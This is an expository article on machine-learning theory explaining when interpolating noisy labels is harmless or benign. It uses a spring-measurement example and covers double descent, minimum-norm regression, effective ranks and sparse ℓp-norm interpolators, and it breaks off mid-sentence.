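# When fitting noisy training data is harmless, and what a perfect fit says about trusting a model

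## Fitting noise, inductive bias and the meaning of "harmless"

In supervised learning, the most common kind of machine learning, an algorithm receives example inputs with answers attached, called labels, and returns a function that predicts the answers for other inputs. Some labels are wrong, for example because an annotator marked a cat as a dog or a sensor misread. Label noise is the random part of these mistakes, which nobody could predict from the input. Large neural networks often reproduce every wrong label in their training data, and many of them still predict well on new data, although statistics textbooks long taught that a model should not reproduce noise. Fitting every training example exactly, noise included, is called interpolation. Since about 2018, theorists have worked out conditions under which interpolation does little harm to predictions on new data, and others under which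 it does considerable harm. These results are relevant to how much a user can infer from a perfect training fit and good average accuracy about a model's behaviour elsewhere.

### Six readings of a spring

Suppose a spring stretches exactly one centimetre for every kilogram that hangs from it. A student hangs 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 kg and writes down the stretch each time, but gets two readings wrong, writing 4 cm at 2 kg and 3 cm at 4 kg. The labels are therefore 0, 1, 4, 3, 3 and 5.

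The least-squares straight line misses most of these readings slightly. At 6 kg it predicts a stretch of 5.67 cm, and the true stretch is 6 cm. A polynomial of degree five has six coefficients, so exactly one such curve passes through all six readings. It reproduces both mistakes and makes large errors at other weights, predicting a stretch of −0.96 cm at 0.5 kg and −9 cm at 6 kg. Another function that fits every reading is the straight line with a spike added at each of the six weights, one gram wide and just tall enough to reach the reading. At almost any new weight, this function predicts exactly what the line predicts.

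Training error is the average loss over the training examples. With squared loss, n examples and a learned function f, it is

(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

For the line it is 0.75, and for the polynomial and the spiked line it is zero. Risk is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same source as the training data. Fresh labels contain noise as well, so even the best possible predictor, here written g, has some risk. Excess risk removes that unavoidable part:

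excess risk of f = E[(y − f(x))²] − E[(y − g(x))²]

where E denotes an average over fresh examples. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, use this definition. If the fresh weights fall evenly between 0 and 5 kg, the excess risk is 0.07 for the line, 0.07 for the spiked line and 1.24 for the polynomial. Two functions with the same perfect training error differ by a factor of more than fifteen.

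The usual way to avoid fitting noise is regularisation. Ridge regularisation adds a penalty on the size of the function, so that the learner minimises

(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + (λ/n) ‖f‖²

In a linear model, ‖f‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. A large λ gives a function with a small norm that leaves some training error. As λ shrinks to zero, a learner flexible enough to fit everything approaches the minimum-norm interpolator, which has the smallest norm of all the functions that fit the training data exactly. Early stopping has a similar effect. Gradient descent lowers the training error in many small steps, and the practitioner stops it before the error reaches zero. Aerni, Milanta and colleagues (2023), in *Strong Inductive Biases Provably Prevent Harmless Interpolation*, treat early stopping as the neural-network counterpart of the ridge penalty, since the two behave alike statistically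 under squared loss. In linear regression with more parameters than examples, gradient descent that starts from zero and runs to the end reaches the minimum-norm interpolator (*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, 2026). An interpolator and its regularised version are therefore often the same learner at two settings, so comparing them is meaningful.

### Two things called bias

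Imagine that the student repeats the six measurements many times, with fresh random errors, and fits a new function each time. Let m(x) be the average of all the resulting predictions at weight x. The excess risk, averaged over the training noise, then splits in two:

average excess risk = E[(m(x) − g(x))²] + E[(f(x) − m(x))²]

The first term is the squared statistical bias, the error that remains after averaging the predictions over the noise. The second is the variance, the error from predictions changing with the particular noise in the training set. The split follows from writing f − g as (f − m) + (m − g), squaring, and averaging over the noise. The cross term vanishes because f − m averages to zero and m − g does not depend on the noise.

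Suppose the reading errors have mean zero and a variance of 1 cm² at every weight. A crude learner ignores the weight and always predicts the average of the six readings. Its variance is only 0.17, but its squared statistical bias is 2.08, because a constant cannot match a sloped line. The line has no statistical bias here and a variance of 0.29. The degree-five polynomial has no statistical bias either, so its errors are all variance. At half a kilogram, its variance is 2.5, compared with 0.4 for the line.

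Inductive bias is a learner's preference among the functions that fit its data, and the learner has it before any data arrive. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) repeats a distinction between a restriction, which rules some functions out, and a preference, which only ranks them. A learner restricted to straight lines could not interpolate the six readings. An interpolating learner can usually choose among many exact fits, so its preference determines what it predicts between the examples. Aerni and colleagues call an inductive bias strong when the learner heavily favours solutions with a certain structure, such as dependence on only a few inputs.

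Statistical bias, by contrast, depends on the target as well as the learner. A preference for straight lines produces no statistical bias on this spring but a lot on one that stiffens as it stretches. When the preferred structure matches the truth, a stronger inductive bias tends to lower the statistical bias. In the kernel regressions that Aerni and colleagues analysed (linear models over a very large set of derived features), it also made interpolators more sensitive to noise. The spring gives a rough idea of why. The polynomial is one smooth formula for all weights, so a wrong reading at 2 kg shifts the prediction at half a kilogram. The learner that produces the spiked line prefers a broadly straight shape but barely penalises spikes, so the error stays where it occurred. In linear regression, how much noise can be absorbed locally in this way depends on the effective rank of the data,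 a count of the directions that have similar variance.

### The classical warning and what unsettled it

Textbooks teach that a model can be too simple or too flexible. *Reconsidering Overfitting in the Age of Overparameterized Models* (Frei, Muthukumar and Yang, 2023) illustrates this by fitting polynomials to 20 noisy points. A polynomial of degree 2 is not flexible enough to follow the true curve, one of degree 20 swings wildly between the points, and one of degree 5 does well. As flexibility increases, test error falls and then rises in a U shape, and practitioners look for the lowest point. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes one standard textbook's warning that models with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". Bartlett and colleagues quote a passage from the same book that calls interpolating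 fits "unlikely to predict future data well at all".

The warning draws on theorems about capacity, which is roughly the ability of a class of functions to fit arbitrary labels. If capacity is finite and the sample is large enough, training error is close to risk for every function in the class at once, so a low training error is good evidence of a low risk. This no longer holds when a model interpolates noisy labels. If even the best classifier errs on 10 per cent of fresh labels, an interpolator has a training error of zero and a risk of at least 10 per cent, however many examples it has seen. But as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, the theorems give conditions for a guarantee, and no theorem states that a learner without the guarantee must predict badly. That conclusion was an intuition, though a lot of experience supported it.

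*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016; published 2017) challenged the intuition. Its experiments replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one. A version of the Inception image network, with about 1.6 million parameters, fitted the random labels with 100 per cent accuracy. It scored 9.78 per cent on test images, about chance level. With the true labels and no explicit regularisation, the same network again fitted the training set perfectly, but scored 85.75 per cent on the test set. Adding data augmentation and a ridge-style penalty raised that only to 89.05 per cent. On ImageNet, with a million images and a thousand classes, a larger network fitted 95.20 per cent of random labels. A network that can memorise random labels has far too much capacity for the classical guarantee,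 yet the CIFAR-10 network predicted well when trained on real ones.

The runs in which Zhang and colleagues corrupted only a fraction of the labels are more informative about the harm noise does. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, and test error rose steadily towards 90 per cent as the fraction approached one. The networks had evidently learned whatever signal remained. But the rise in test error doesn't show whether fitting the wrong labels did any damage, because a regularised network would also have done worse with poorer data. Finding out requires comparing a regularised network with one that fits the noise perfectly, using the same data.

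Belkin and colleagues then extended the U-shaped curve past the point of perfect fit. They fitted models with a growing number of random features to 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Test error fell, rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where the model could only just fit the data, and then fell below its earlier minimum. They named the pattern double descent and the location of the peak the interpolation threshold. The degree-five polynomial, with six coefficients for six readings, is at such a threshold. Past the threshold, many functions fit the data exactly, and choosing the one with the smallest norm can give a smoother function. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, the norm of the interpolating solution dropped from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000.

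Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same shape in modern image networks and in Transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They randomly corrupted 15 per cent of the labels in CIFAR-10 and varied the network's width. Test error peaked near the threshold, and more label noise made the peak higher. Test error also rose and then fell again during training when the network was large enough. Early stopping helped mainly in a narrow range around the threshold. Frei and colleagues read the same experiment as evidence that interpolation does no worse than regularisation for large networks.

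Double descent did not overturn the decomposition of error into bias and variance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes the peak largely to variance, which rises sharply near the threshold and can then decline. The pattern is also not specific to neural networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back three decades and reproduces it in a linear model. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), the mathematics is rigorous for linear, random-feature and kernel models, but a complete theory is still missing. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) note that nobody should expect double descent under appropriate regularisation, and that studies of how language models improve with scale generally do not show it. Double descent is probably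 best seen as the observation that reopened the subject, rather than as a rule about the models people now use.

### Harmless is a comparison, benign is a limit

The literature has several names for interpolation that turns out well, and authors often use them interchangeably. Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer "benign interpolation" because, in their view, "overfitting" already implies harm. These names cover two different claims, which Frei and colleagues list separately.

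Aerni and colleagues call interpolation harmless when it does no worse than the best regularised or early-stopped version of the same learner. In benign overfitting, the learner interpolates noisy data, yet its excess risk tends to zero as the data grow, so it approaches the best possible predictor. A practitioner can learn from harmlessness whether regularising or stopping early would have helped, but not whether the learner predicts well.

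The spring example shows the gap. The crude learner always predicts the average reading of 2.67 cm, but with six spikes of its own, it fits every reading exactly.

| Learner | Training error | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average reading | 2.89 | 2.11 |
| Average reading with spikes | 0 | 2.11 |
| Straight line | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Straight line with spikes | 0 | 0.07 |
| Degree-five polynomial | 0 | 1.24 |

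Penalizing the height of the spikes would turn the second learner back into the first and gain nothing, so the spiked average interpolates harmlessly. It is also nearly useless, because it predicts 2.67 cm at every new weight. The polynomial interpolates harmfully, because a heavy penalty on its squared and higher terms would bring it back to the straight line and cut its excess risk from 1.24 to 0.07. Even without the penalty, though, the polynomial predicts better than the spiked average.

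Real learners can fail in the same way as the spiked average. In *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019) studied linear models with many more features than examples. As the number of features grows, the minimum-norm interpolator can spread the noise so thinly that it barely affects predictions. But the true signal may also "bleed" into many irrelevant features, which pushes the model towards predicting zero for everything. A ridge penalty doesn't fix this, because it spreads the signal in the same way.

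More data widens the gap between the two spiked learners. With thousands of readings, the random errors average out and the fitted line approaches the true one. If the spikes also narrow fast enough that their total width shrinks to zero, the spiked line overfits benignly. The spiked average stays far from the true line however many readings the student takes. Tempered overfitting falls between benign overfitting and outright failure, with excess risk that settles at a finite value above zero.

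Benign overfitting does not imply harmlessness either. An interpolator could have an excess risk of 0.1 with a thousand examples and 0.001 with a hundred thousand, while the best regularised version of the same learner reaches 0.01 and 0.0001. The interpolator's overfitting is benign because its risk is approaching the lowest possible, but at both sample sizes its excess risk is ten times that of the regularised version.

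## How a minimum-norm solution absorbs noise

Linear regression with more parameters than examples can produce a function very similar to a straight line with a spike added at every training point, provided that the inputs vary slightly in a very large number of directions. The survey *Deep learning* (2021) describes this function as a simple part plus a spiky part that barely affects test error. In the linear case, a few lines of algebra show where both parts come from and how much the spiky part increases test error.

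### The smallest exact solution

Suppose there are n examples, each with p > n numerical features. The inputs form the rows of an n × p matrix X, and the labels form a vector y. The true relation is linear, y = Xθ* + ε, where ε is label noise with variance σ². A coefficient vector θ interpolates if Xθ = y. This is a system of n equations in p unknowns, so it normally has infinitely many solutions.

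Every coefficient vector splits into a weighted sum of the training inputs, Xᵀa, and a remainder u at right angles to all of them, so that Xu = 0. The remainder does not affect the predictions on the training data, but it does make the vector longer, because ‖θ‖² = ‖Xᵀa‖² + ‖u‖². The shortest exact solution therefore has no remainder. The condition Xθ = y becomes XXᵀa = y, which gives a = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y and

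θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

Gradient descent from zero ends at the same vector because each step adds a multiple of Xᵀ(y − Xθ) to the coefficients, which is a weighted sum of training inputs. The coefficients therefore never acquire a remainder. If the steps are small enough to converge, the limit fits the data and has no remainder, and θ̂ is the only vector with both properties. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) give this proof in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*. From another starting point, gradient descent would keep any remainder it began with. Shamir (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, extends the argument from squared loss to any loss that reaches zero at exactly one prediction for each label.

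For a new input x, the model predicts

xᵀθ̂ = a₁(x₁·x) + a₂(x₂·x) + … + aₙ(xₙ·x)

Noise in the labels affects the prediction through the weights a. The size of this effect depends on the inner products between the new input and the training inputs.

### Weak directions as a built-in penalty

Inputs usually vary more in some directions than in others. A suitable rotation of the axes makes the features uncorrelated, and the variances along the new axes are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. For example, a training set might have 1,000 examples whose inputs have variance 1 in each of ten strong directions and variance 0.0001 in each of 100,000 weak ones, with only the strong directions affecting the true label.

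Let S be the ten columns of X for the strong directions and W the 100,000 columns for the weak ones, so that XXᵀ = SSᵀ + WWᵀ. Each diagonal entry of WWᵀ is the squared length of one example's weak part, a sum of 100,000 squares that average 0.0001, so it is close to 10. Each off-diagonal entry is the inner product of two different examples' weak parts. Its terms have random signs and mostly cancel, which leaves a typical size of √100,000 × 0.0001, or about 0.03. WWᵀ is therefore close to ten times the identity matrix I. The off-diagonal entries are small, but there are enough of them to spread the eigenvalues of WWᵀ, which range from about 8.1 to 12.1 for Gaussian inputs.

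Putting 10·I in place of WWᵀ gives the fitted coefficients on the strong directions:

Sᵀ(SSᵀ + 10·I)⁻¹y = (SᵀS + 10·I)⁻¹Sᵀy

The right-hand side is ridge regression on the ten strong directions alone, with a penalty of λ = 10. This penalty is the total variance of the weak directions, not a value anyone chose. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data Can Be Zero*, proved that the equivalence becomes exact in the limit of many weak directions. They add q columns of random numbers with variance λ/q to a data set and take the minimum-norm solution. As q grows, its predictions and its coefficients on the original predictors both converge to those of ridge regression with penalty λ. In a simulation with 64 examples and 50 ordinary predictors, about 200 random columns were enough to come very close to the limit.

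In the example, the penalty shrinks the strong coefficients by only about 1 per cent. With 1,000 training examples and a variance of 1, SᵀS is close to 1,000·I, so the penalty multiplies these coefficients by about 1,000/1,010.

Ridge regression leaves a residual at each training example, and here that residual is roughly the example's label noise, εᵢ. Because the model interpolates, the weak directions must supply exactly this residual. This takes weights aᵢ of about εᵢ/10, since the inner product of example i's weak part with itself is about 10. At a new input, the inner product with each training example's weak part is only about 0.03, with a random sign. The 1,000 contributions are typically 0.003σ each, and because their signs are random they add up to only about 0.1σ, or 0.01σ² when squared. The fit therefore has a spike at each training example, and almost no new input is close enough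 to a spike for its prediction to change much.

The size of the weak coefficients gives the same answer. In *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021) show that the coefficient vector an interpolator needs to fit the noise has length at most roughly σ√(n/total weak variance), which is 10σ here. Multiplying the squared length, 100σ², by the variance of 0.0001 along each weak direction gives 0.01σ². Although this vector is long, it has little effect on predictions, provided that new inputs also vary very little along the weak directions.

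### The theorem and its two effective ranks

The weak directions in the example all have the same variance. The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues covers any pattern of variances v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ v₃ and so on. For a split after the first k directions, it uses two effective ranks of the remaining ones, the tail:

rₖ = (vₖ₊₁ + vₖ₊₂ + …) / vₖ₊₁

Rₖ = (vₖ₊₁ + vₖ₊₂ + …)² / (vₖ₊₁² + vₖ₊₂² + …)

Both ranks equal q if the tail consists of q equal variances, and they are lower if the variances are unequal. For example, if one direction in a tail of 100,000 has as much variance as all the others together, rₖ is 2 and Rₖ is about 4. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how much noise a model can store.

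The rank rₖ determines where the tail begins. The total tail variance acts as the penalty, and n·vₖ₊₁ measures how much information the data give about the strongest tail direction. When rₖ is much larger than n, the penalty outweighs the data in every tail direction, and the model barely learns the true coefficients there. Rₖ measures how well the tail can absorb noise. A short calculation in Shamir shows that 1/Rₖ is the average squared inner product between two examples' tail parts, divided by the square of their average squared length. When Rₖ is large, different examples have nearly perpendicular tail parts, so the model can fit the noise in one example with little effect on its fit to the others.

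Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ ≥ bn. Here b, c and c₁ are constants above 1 that depend only on the tails of the input distribution. If k* is at least n/c₁, or no such k exists, the expected excess risk is at least σ²/c, and overfitting cannot be benign. Otherwise, taking k = k*, with probability at least 1 − δ,

excess risk ≤ signal term + c·log(1/δ)·σ²·(k/n + n/Rₖ)

and the expected excess risk is at least (σ²/c)(k/n + n/Rₖ). (In the upper bound, σ² strictly stands for a parameter that also controls the noise's tails.) Since the upper and lower bounds have the same form, the noise cost is k/n + n/Rₖ times the noise variance, up to constants.

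The k/n term is the usual error from estimating k coefficients from n noisy examples, which least squares on the strong directions alone would also have. The n/Rₖ term is the additional error from interpolation. In the example, r₀ is 20, and rₖ stays below 20 until the tail excludes all ten strong directions. At k = 10, it jumps to 10/0.0001 = 100,000, a hundred times the sample size. R₁₀ is also 100,000.

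| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating the strong coefficients, k/n | 10 / 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Storing the noise, n/Rₖ | 1,000 / 100,000 | 0.01 |
| Noise cost, in units of σ² | 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.02 |

The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so it gives only the order of magnitude, but the direct calculation above also gave 0.01σ² for the stored noise. For directions of equal variance, Hastie and colleagues derive an exact limit of σ²/(p/n − 1), which is 0.0101σ² with a hundred directions per example. With only two directions per example, the same formula gives an added prediction error of σ², the entire noise variance. A model with only slightly more parameters than examples can therefore interpolate the data, but the noise it fits adds substantial prediction error.

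### Keeping the signal

A predictor can be inaccurate even when noise adds little to its error, so the theorem has a separate term for the signal. This term is at most a constant times ‖θ*‖²v₁ times the largest of √(r₀/n), r₀/n and √(log(1/δ)/n). In the example, r₀/n is only 0.02, but its square root is 0.14, so the bound is loose.

Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, found a much sharper expression. Any signal in the tail goes straight into the error. The coefficients on the strong directions contribute, up to constants,

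(total tail variance / n)² × (θ₁*²/v₁ + … + θₖ*²/vₖ)

In the example this is (10/1,000)² = 0.0001 times the signal variance, which matches the 1 per cent shrinkage found earlier, so the model keeps almost all of the signal.

Raising the variance of each weak direction from 0.0001 to 0.01 shows why the noise condition is not enough. There are still 100,000 equal weak directions, so R₁₀ and the bound on the error from noise do not change. But the total weak variance, and with it the built-in penalty, rises to 1,000. This equals the weight of the data, so the strong coefficients shrink by half and the model loses about a quarter of the signal variance. The loss is more severe when all directions have equal variance. According to Hastie and colleagues, a share of 1 − n/p of the signal then becomes error, which is 99 per cent with a hundred features per example. Muthukumar and colleagues described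 this failure as the signal bleeding into irrelevant features.

For the two-group setting with the Euclidean norm, *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* summarizes the requirements in two inequalities. The total weak variance must be much smaller than n, and n must be much smaller than the number of weak directions. In the example, these three numbers are 10, 1,000 and 100,000. Other norms change these two inequalities. The number of strong directions must also be small compared with n.

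None of this guarantees that interpolation is harmless. An explicit ridge penalty λ adds to the built-in penalty of 10. In Tsigler and Bartlett's formulas, with constants dropped, storing noise then adds σ²/(10 + λ)² to the excess risk, and shrinkage adds ((10 + λ)/1,000)² times the signal variance. If the signal variance equals the noise variance, an extra penalty of 20 lowers the total excess risk from about 0.020σ² to 0.012σ², so regularisation would have helped even though interpolation does little harm. If the signal variance is a hundred times the noise variance, the same extra penalty raises the excess risk from about 0.03σ² to 0.10σ², and no positive penalty helps noticeably.

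With an even stronger signal, the built-in penalty is too large, so the best explicit penalty is negative and cancels part of it. Kobak and colleagues simulated 64 examples with 1,000 correlated predictors and found the lowest error at λ = −150. They also used the activity of 3,116 genes in 64 rats to predict ten clinical measurements. With 50 randomly chosen genes, ridge regression clearly needed a positive penalty. With all the genes, the smallest penalty they tried gave the lowest error for five of the ten measurements and came close to the lowest for four others. They attribute this to a few high-variance directions that predict the measurements and many low-variance ones that regularise. Real data can evidently meet the conditions for nearly harmless interpolation, at least when the labels depend on the directions in which the inputs vary most.

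### Why growing dimensions help

Because benign overfitting is defined by a limit, it matters what else changes as n grows. Bartlett and colleagues first fix a single distribution with infinitely many directions. The variances must then fall quickly enough that their sum is finite, since otherwise the signal term does not vanish, but slowly enough to leave a large effective rank in the tail.

Suppose the variances fall as k^(−α). If α is 1 or less, their sum is infinite. If α is greater than 1, the tail after k directions sums to about k^(1−α)/(α − 1), so rₖ is about k/(α − 1). Reaching rₖ ≥ bn then requires k proportional to n, so k/n does not go to zero. A pure power law is therefore never benign. Bartlett and colleagues proved that variances of the form 1/(k^α·ln^β(k + 1)) are benign only if α is exactly 1 and β is greater than 1. Even then, the two ranks imply that the error from noise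 falls only in proportion to 1/ln n, so going from a thousand examples to a million would only halve it.

The conditions for benign overfitting are much less delicate when the number of directions is finite and grows faster than the sample. The variances then always have a finite sum, so the tail can be completely flat. In one case that Bartlett and colleagues analyse, the variances decay exponentially, which would rule out benign overfitting in infinite dimensions. But the inputs also contain a little noise of equal variance in each of p directions, which puts a floor under the variances. Overfitting is then benign if and only if p grows faster than n and the total variance of the added noise grows more slowly than n but is not exponentially small compared with n. The last condition is easy to satisfy. It is needed because, if the floor were exponentially low, a number of directions proportional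 to n would stand out above it, and k/n would not vanish.

These results concern a sequence of problems in which the number of directions grows with the sample size, so they do not imply that collecting more data from one fixed source will help an interpolator. In the example, k/n falls with n while n/Rₖ rises, and their sum is smallest at 1,000 examples. With 10,000 examples and the same 100,000 weak directions, the error from noise is about 0.1σ², five times as high. As n approaches the number of directions, the model approaches the interpolation threshold and its double-descent peak. A regularised model could use the additional examples, but the interpolator must also fit their noise.

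### What the assumptions contribute

Bartlett and colleagues assume that the inputs, after rotation and rescaling, have independent sub-Gaussian components. A random variable z with mean zero is sub-Gaussian if, for some constant s and every t,

E[exp(tz)] ≤ exp(s²t²/2)

The extreme values of a sub-Gaussian variable are, roughly, no more common than those of a Gaussian variable. Bounded variables are also sub-Gaussian. The proof needs the sub-Gaussian assumption to show that once rₖ exceeds bn, all n eigenvalues of the tail matrix (WWᵀ in the example) lie within a constant factor of one another, except with a probability that falls exponentially in n. Without it, a few examples could have far longer weak parts than the rest. The built-in penalty would then differ from example to example, and the fit would give those examples less weight.

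Tsigler and Bartlett later dropped the assumption that the components are independent, which lets their results cover many kernel regressions. *Benign overfitting without concentration* (Shang, 2021) gives a sufficient condition for benign overfitting with heavy-tailed inputs. It replaces the sub-Gaussian assumption on the inputs with a small-ball condition, which requires that the inputs not be too concentrated near zero, but it still assumes that the label noise is sub-Gaussian.

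The assumption that the true relation is linear is harder to drop. Shamir constructs a case in which the label is exp(x₁), with x₁ uniform on an interval around zero, and the weak parts are longer for examples with larger labels. If the interval runs from −1 to 1, the best linear predictor has a slope of about 1.10 on x₁. The minimum-norm interpolator gives less weight to examples with long weak parts, and its slope converges to zero. If the true relation were linear, the unequal weights would not matter, because any weighting would lead to the same coefficients in the limit. Shamir concludes that benign overfitting should not be expected in general for regression, since exactly linear relations are rare in practice. For classification, however, he proves benign overfitting for at least some positive noise level under almost any distribution of the strong features, provided the classes are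 linearly separable apart from label noise.

A similar caution applies to neural networks. A very wide network whose weights barely move during training behaves like a linear model with a huge but finite number of features, and its eigenvalues can decay slowly, as benign overfitting requires. But Bartlett and colleagues point out that these features do not have independent components, so their theorem does not directly apply even to such a network. Hastie and colleagues note that their models use features fixed in advance, whereas a network usually learns its features while fitting the labels, which could significantly change how an interpolator behaves.

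## Why a preference for sparse solutions makes noise costly

The minimum-norm solution in the previous section kept the signal because the relevant inputs varied much more than the others. In many problems they don't. For example, a handful of genes out of thousands may distinguish two kinds of leukaemia without varying more than the rest. A learner can still find them if it prefers sparse solutions, in which most coefficients are zero. This strong inductive bias works very well with regularisation, but it makes noise more damaging when the learner must fit the noise exactly.

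### A dial between sparse and spread-out solutions

The ℓp norm of a coefficient vector w is

‖w‖ₚ = (|w₁|ᵖ + |w₂|ᵖ + … + |w_d|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here p sets the norm, and d is the number of inputs. A vector with a single non-zero coefficient, equal to 1, and a vector with a hundred coefficients of 0.1 both have an ℓ2 norm, or Euclidean length, of 1. Their norms are 1 and 4.6 at p = 1.2, and 1 and 10 at p = 1. Lowering p increases the norm of a solution spread over many inputs, so the minimum-norm interpolator becomes sparser. At p = 1, the method is called basis pursuit, and the solution has at most as many non-zero coefficients as there are training examples.

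In *Fast Rates for Noisy Interpolation Require Rethinking the Effects of Inductive Bias*, Donhauser, Ruggeri and colleagues (2022) vary p to change the strength of the inductive bias. In their setting, sparsity is the only clue to the signal. The inputs are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, so they are isotropic, with the same variance in every direction. The label is the first input plus noise of variance σ². The true vector w* = (1, 0, …, 0) is one-sparse, and the excess risk of an estimate ŵ is the squared Euclidean distance ‖ŵ − w*‖². A learner that always predicts zero has an excess risk of 1.

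### The two ends of the dial

Suppose there are 400 examples and 20,000 inputs, and that clean labels equal the first input's 400 values. The learner can fit clean labels by giving that input a coefficient of 1 and all others 0, a solution with norm 1 for every p. It can also fit them with a combination of the other 19,999 inputs, but the norm of that solution depends on p.

With p = 1, replacing the column with a mixture of the others increases the norm. The column's inner product with itself is about 400, while its inner products with the other columns are typically about 20 in size and at most about 80. If a mixture's absolute coefficients add up to A, its inner product with the column is at most 80A. To reproduce the column, that inner product must be about 400, so A must be at least 5. Replacing any part of the true coefficient therefore adds at least five times as much to the ℓ1 norm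 as it removes, so the minimum-ℓ1-norm interpolator recovers the truth exactly.

With p = 2, 19,999 tiny coefficients can together reproduce the column at a norm of only √(400/20,000), or 0.14. The minimum-ℓ2-norm interpolator therefore loses almost all the signal, as in the equal-variance case in the previous section, and its excess risk is 0.98.

Noise reverses the ranking. No input generated the noise, so the learner has to fit it with a combination of unrelated inputs. With p = 2, it uses all the inputs, with coefficients of about 0.001σ each. Their squares add up to only 0.02σ², and their ℓ1 norm is about 16σ. The minimum-ℓ1-norm interpolator reduces the ℓ1 norm to about 9σ by using at most 400 inputs that happen to line up well with the noise. Their coefficients are much larger, and so is the sum of their squares.

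Wang, Donhauser and Yang (2021), in *Tight bounds for minimum l1-norm interpolation of noisy data*, proved that the resulting excess risk is

σ² / log(d/n)

up to smaller terms, if the truth is sparse enough and d is much larger than n but not exponentially larger. In the example this is 0.26σ², more than twelve times the noise cost at p = 2. Their simulations with 400 examples and 20,000 inputs followed the formula closely as the noise varied.

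The theorem disproved a conjecture that this error would not vanish. The overfitting is benign because the error vanishes as d/n grows, but it does so extremely slowly. Halving it would take 2,500 inputs per example instead of 50. Interpolation also does harm compared with the lasso, which penalises the ℓ1 norm instead of fitting the labels exactly and has an error of order σ²·log(d)/n. Ignoring constants, that is 0.025σ² here, about a tenth of the interpolator's error.

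Even so, with σ² = 1 the total excess risk is about 0.26 for p = 1 and 1.00 for p = 2. The p = 2 learner does better only when the noise variance exceeds about 4, and at that level both learners do worse than one that always predicts zero.

### Why a moderate preference does better

Donhauser and colleagues proved that values of p between the two ends can have much lower error. Their bound uses the dual exponent q, defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1, which equals 2 at p = 2 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. With high probability, and up to constant factors, the excess risk is at most the larger of two terms:

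signal term = σ^(4−2p) · qᵖ · d^(2p−2) / nᵖ

noise term = σ² · n · exp(cq) / (q·d)

where c is a constant. The matching lower bound has the same signal term, and its noise term is σ²n/d, which no interpolator can beat on such data. For any fixed p, the two bounds therefore agree up to constants once n and d are large.

The signal term measures how much of the true coefficient is missing. It comes from the same comparison of prices as before. For a fixed p above 1 and many Gaussian inputs, the irrelevant inputs can imitate a column of length L at an ℓp norm of about L/K. Here K is the typical ℓq norm of one example's inputs, roughly √q·d^(1/q). If the learner gives the first input a coefficient of 1 − m, the other inputs must supply the noise and the missing signal, which together have length √(n(σ² + m²)). The learner therefore minimises approximately

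(1 − m)ᵖ + (√n/K)ᵖ · (σ² + m²)^(p/2)

For small m, setting the derivative to zero gives m ≈ (K/√n)ᵖ·σ^(2−p), and squaring this gives the signal term. At p = 2, K² is about d, so the approximation fails whenever there are more inputs than examples, and the missing part is then nearly the whole coefficient.

The noise term measures the squared size of the coefficients on the irrelevant inputs. The factor n/d is what this term would be if the noise were spread evenly. The factor exp(cq)/q is the increase from concentrating the noise on fewer inputs, and it grows rapidly as p approaches 1.

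With d = n², ignoring logarithms and factors that depend only on p, the terms shrink at these rates:

| p | Signal term | Noise term |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | n^(−0.7) | n^(−1) |
| 1.2 | n^(−0.4) | n^(−1) |
| 1.3 | n^(−0.1) | n^(−1) |

Above p = 4/3, the error no longer falls to zero. At p = 1, it falls as 1/log n. Going from 100 examples to 10,000 cuts an error of order n^(−0.7) by a factor of 25 but only halves an error of order 1/log n. If p moves slowly towards 1 as d grows, the error falls as 1/n up to logarithmic factors, which is the best rate any method can achieve when the truth has only one nonzero coefficient.

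The theorem gives little guidance for data sets of ordinary size, because it requires p to exceed 1 + κ/log log d for an unspecified constant κ, and log log d is only 2.3 for 20,000 inputs and 2.6 for a million. Simulations are therefore needed. With 100 examples, 5,000 inputs and σ = 1, Donhauser and colleagues found the lowest average error at an intermediate p, close to the point where statistical bias and variance contributed equally. Lowering p reduced the statistical bias but raised the variance. When the data had no noise, p = 1 was best.

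Donhauser and colleagues also tested classifiers on a leukaemia data set with 72 samples and 7,070 inputs. Each classifier had the smallest ℓp norm among those that put every training example on the correct side of the boundary by a fixed amount. The best p was 1 with the original labels and between 1 and 2 after they randomly flipped some of them. This shift agrees with the theory, although it comes from one small data set. They recommend regularised estimators rather than interpolation for noisy data in practice.

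### Inputs that are not Gaussian

These proofs rely on a comparison theorem for Gaussian variables. Kur and Bizeul (2026), in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, obtained nearly the same upper bound for a one-sparse truth with sub-Gaussian inputs. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, from September 2026, covers every p above 1, including infinity, for independent sub-Gaussian inputs. Its setting resembles the Euclidean example, with k strong inputs that carry the signal and m weak inputs of equal variance v that store the noise. Apart from constants and logarithms, overfitting is benign if k is much smaller than n and

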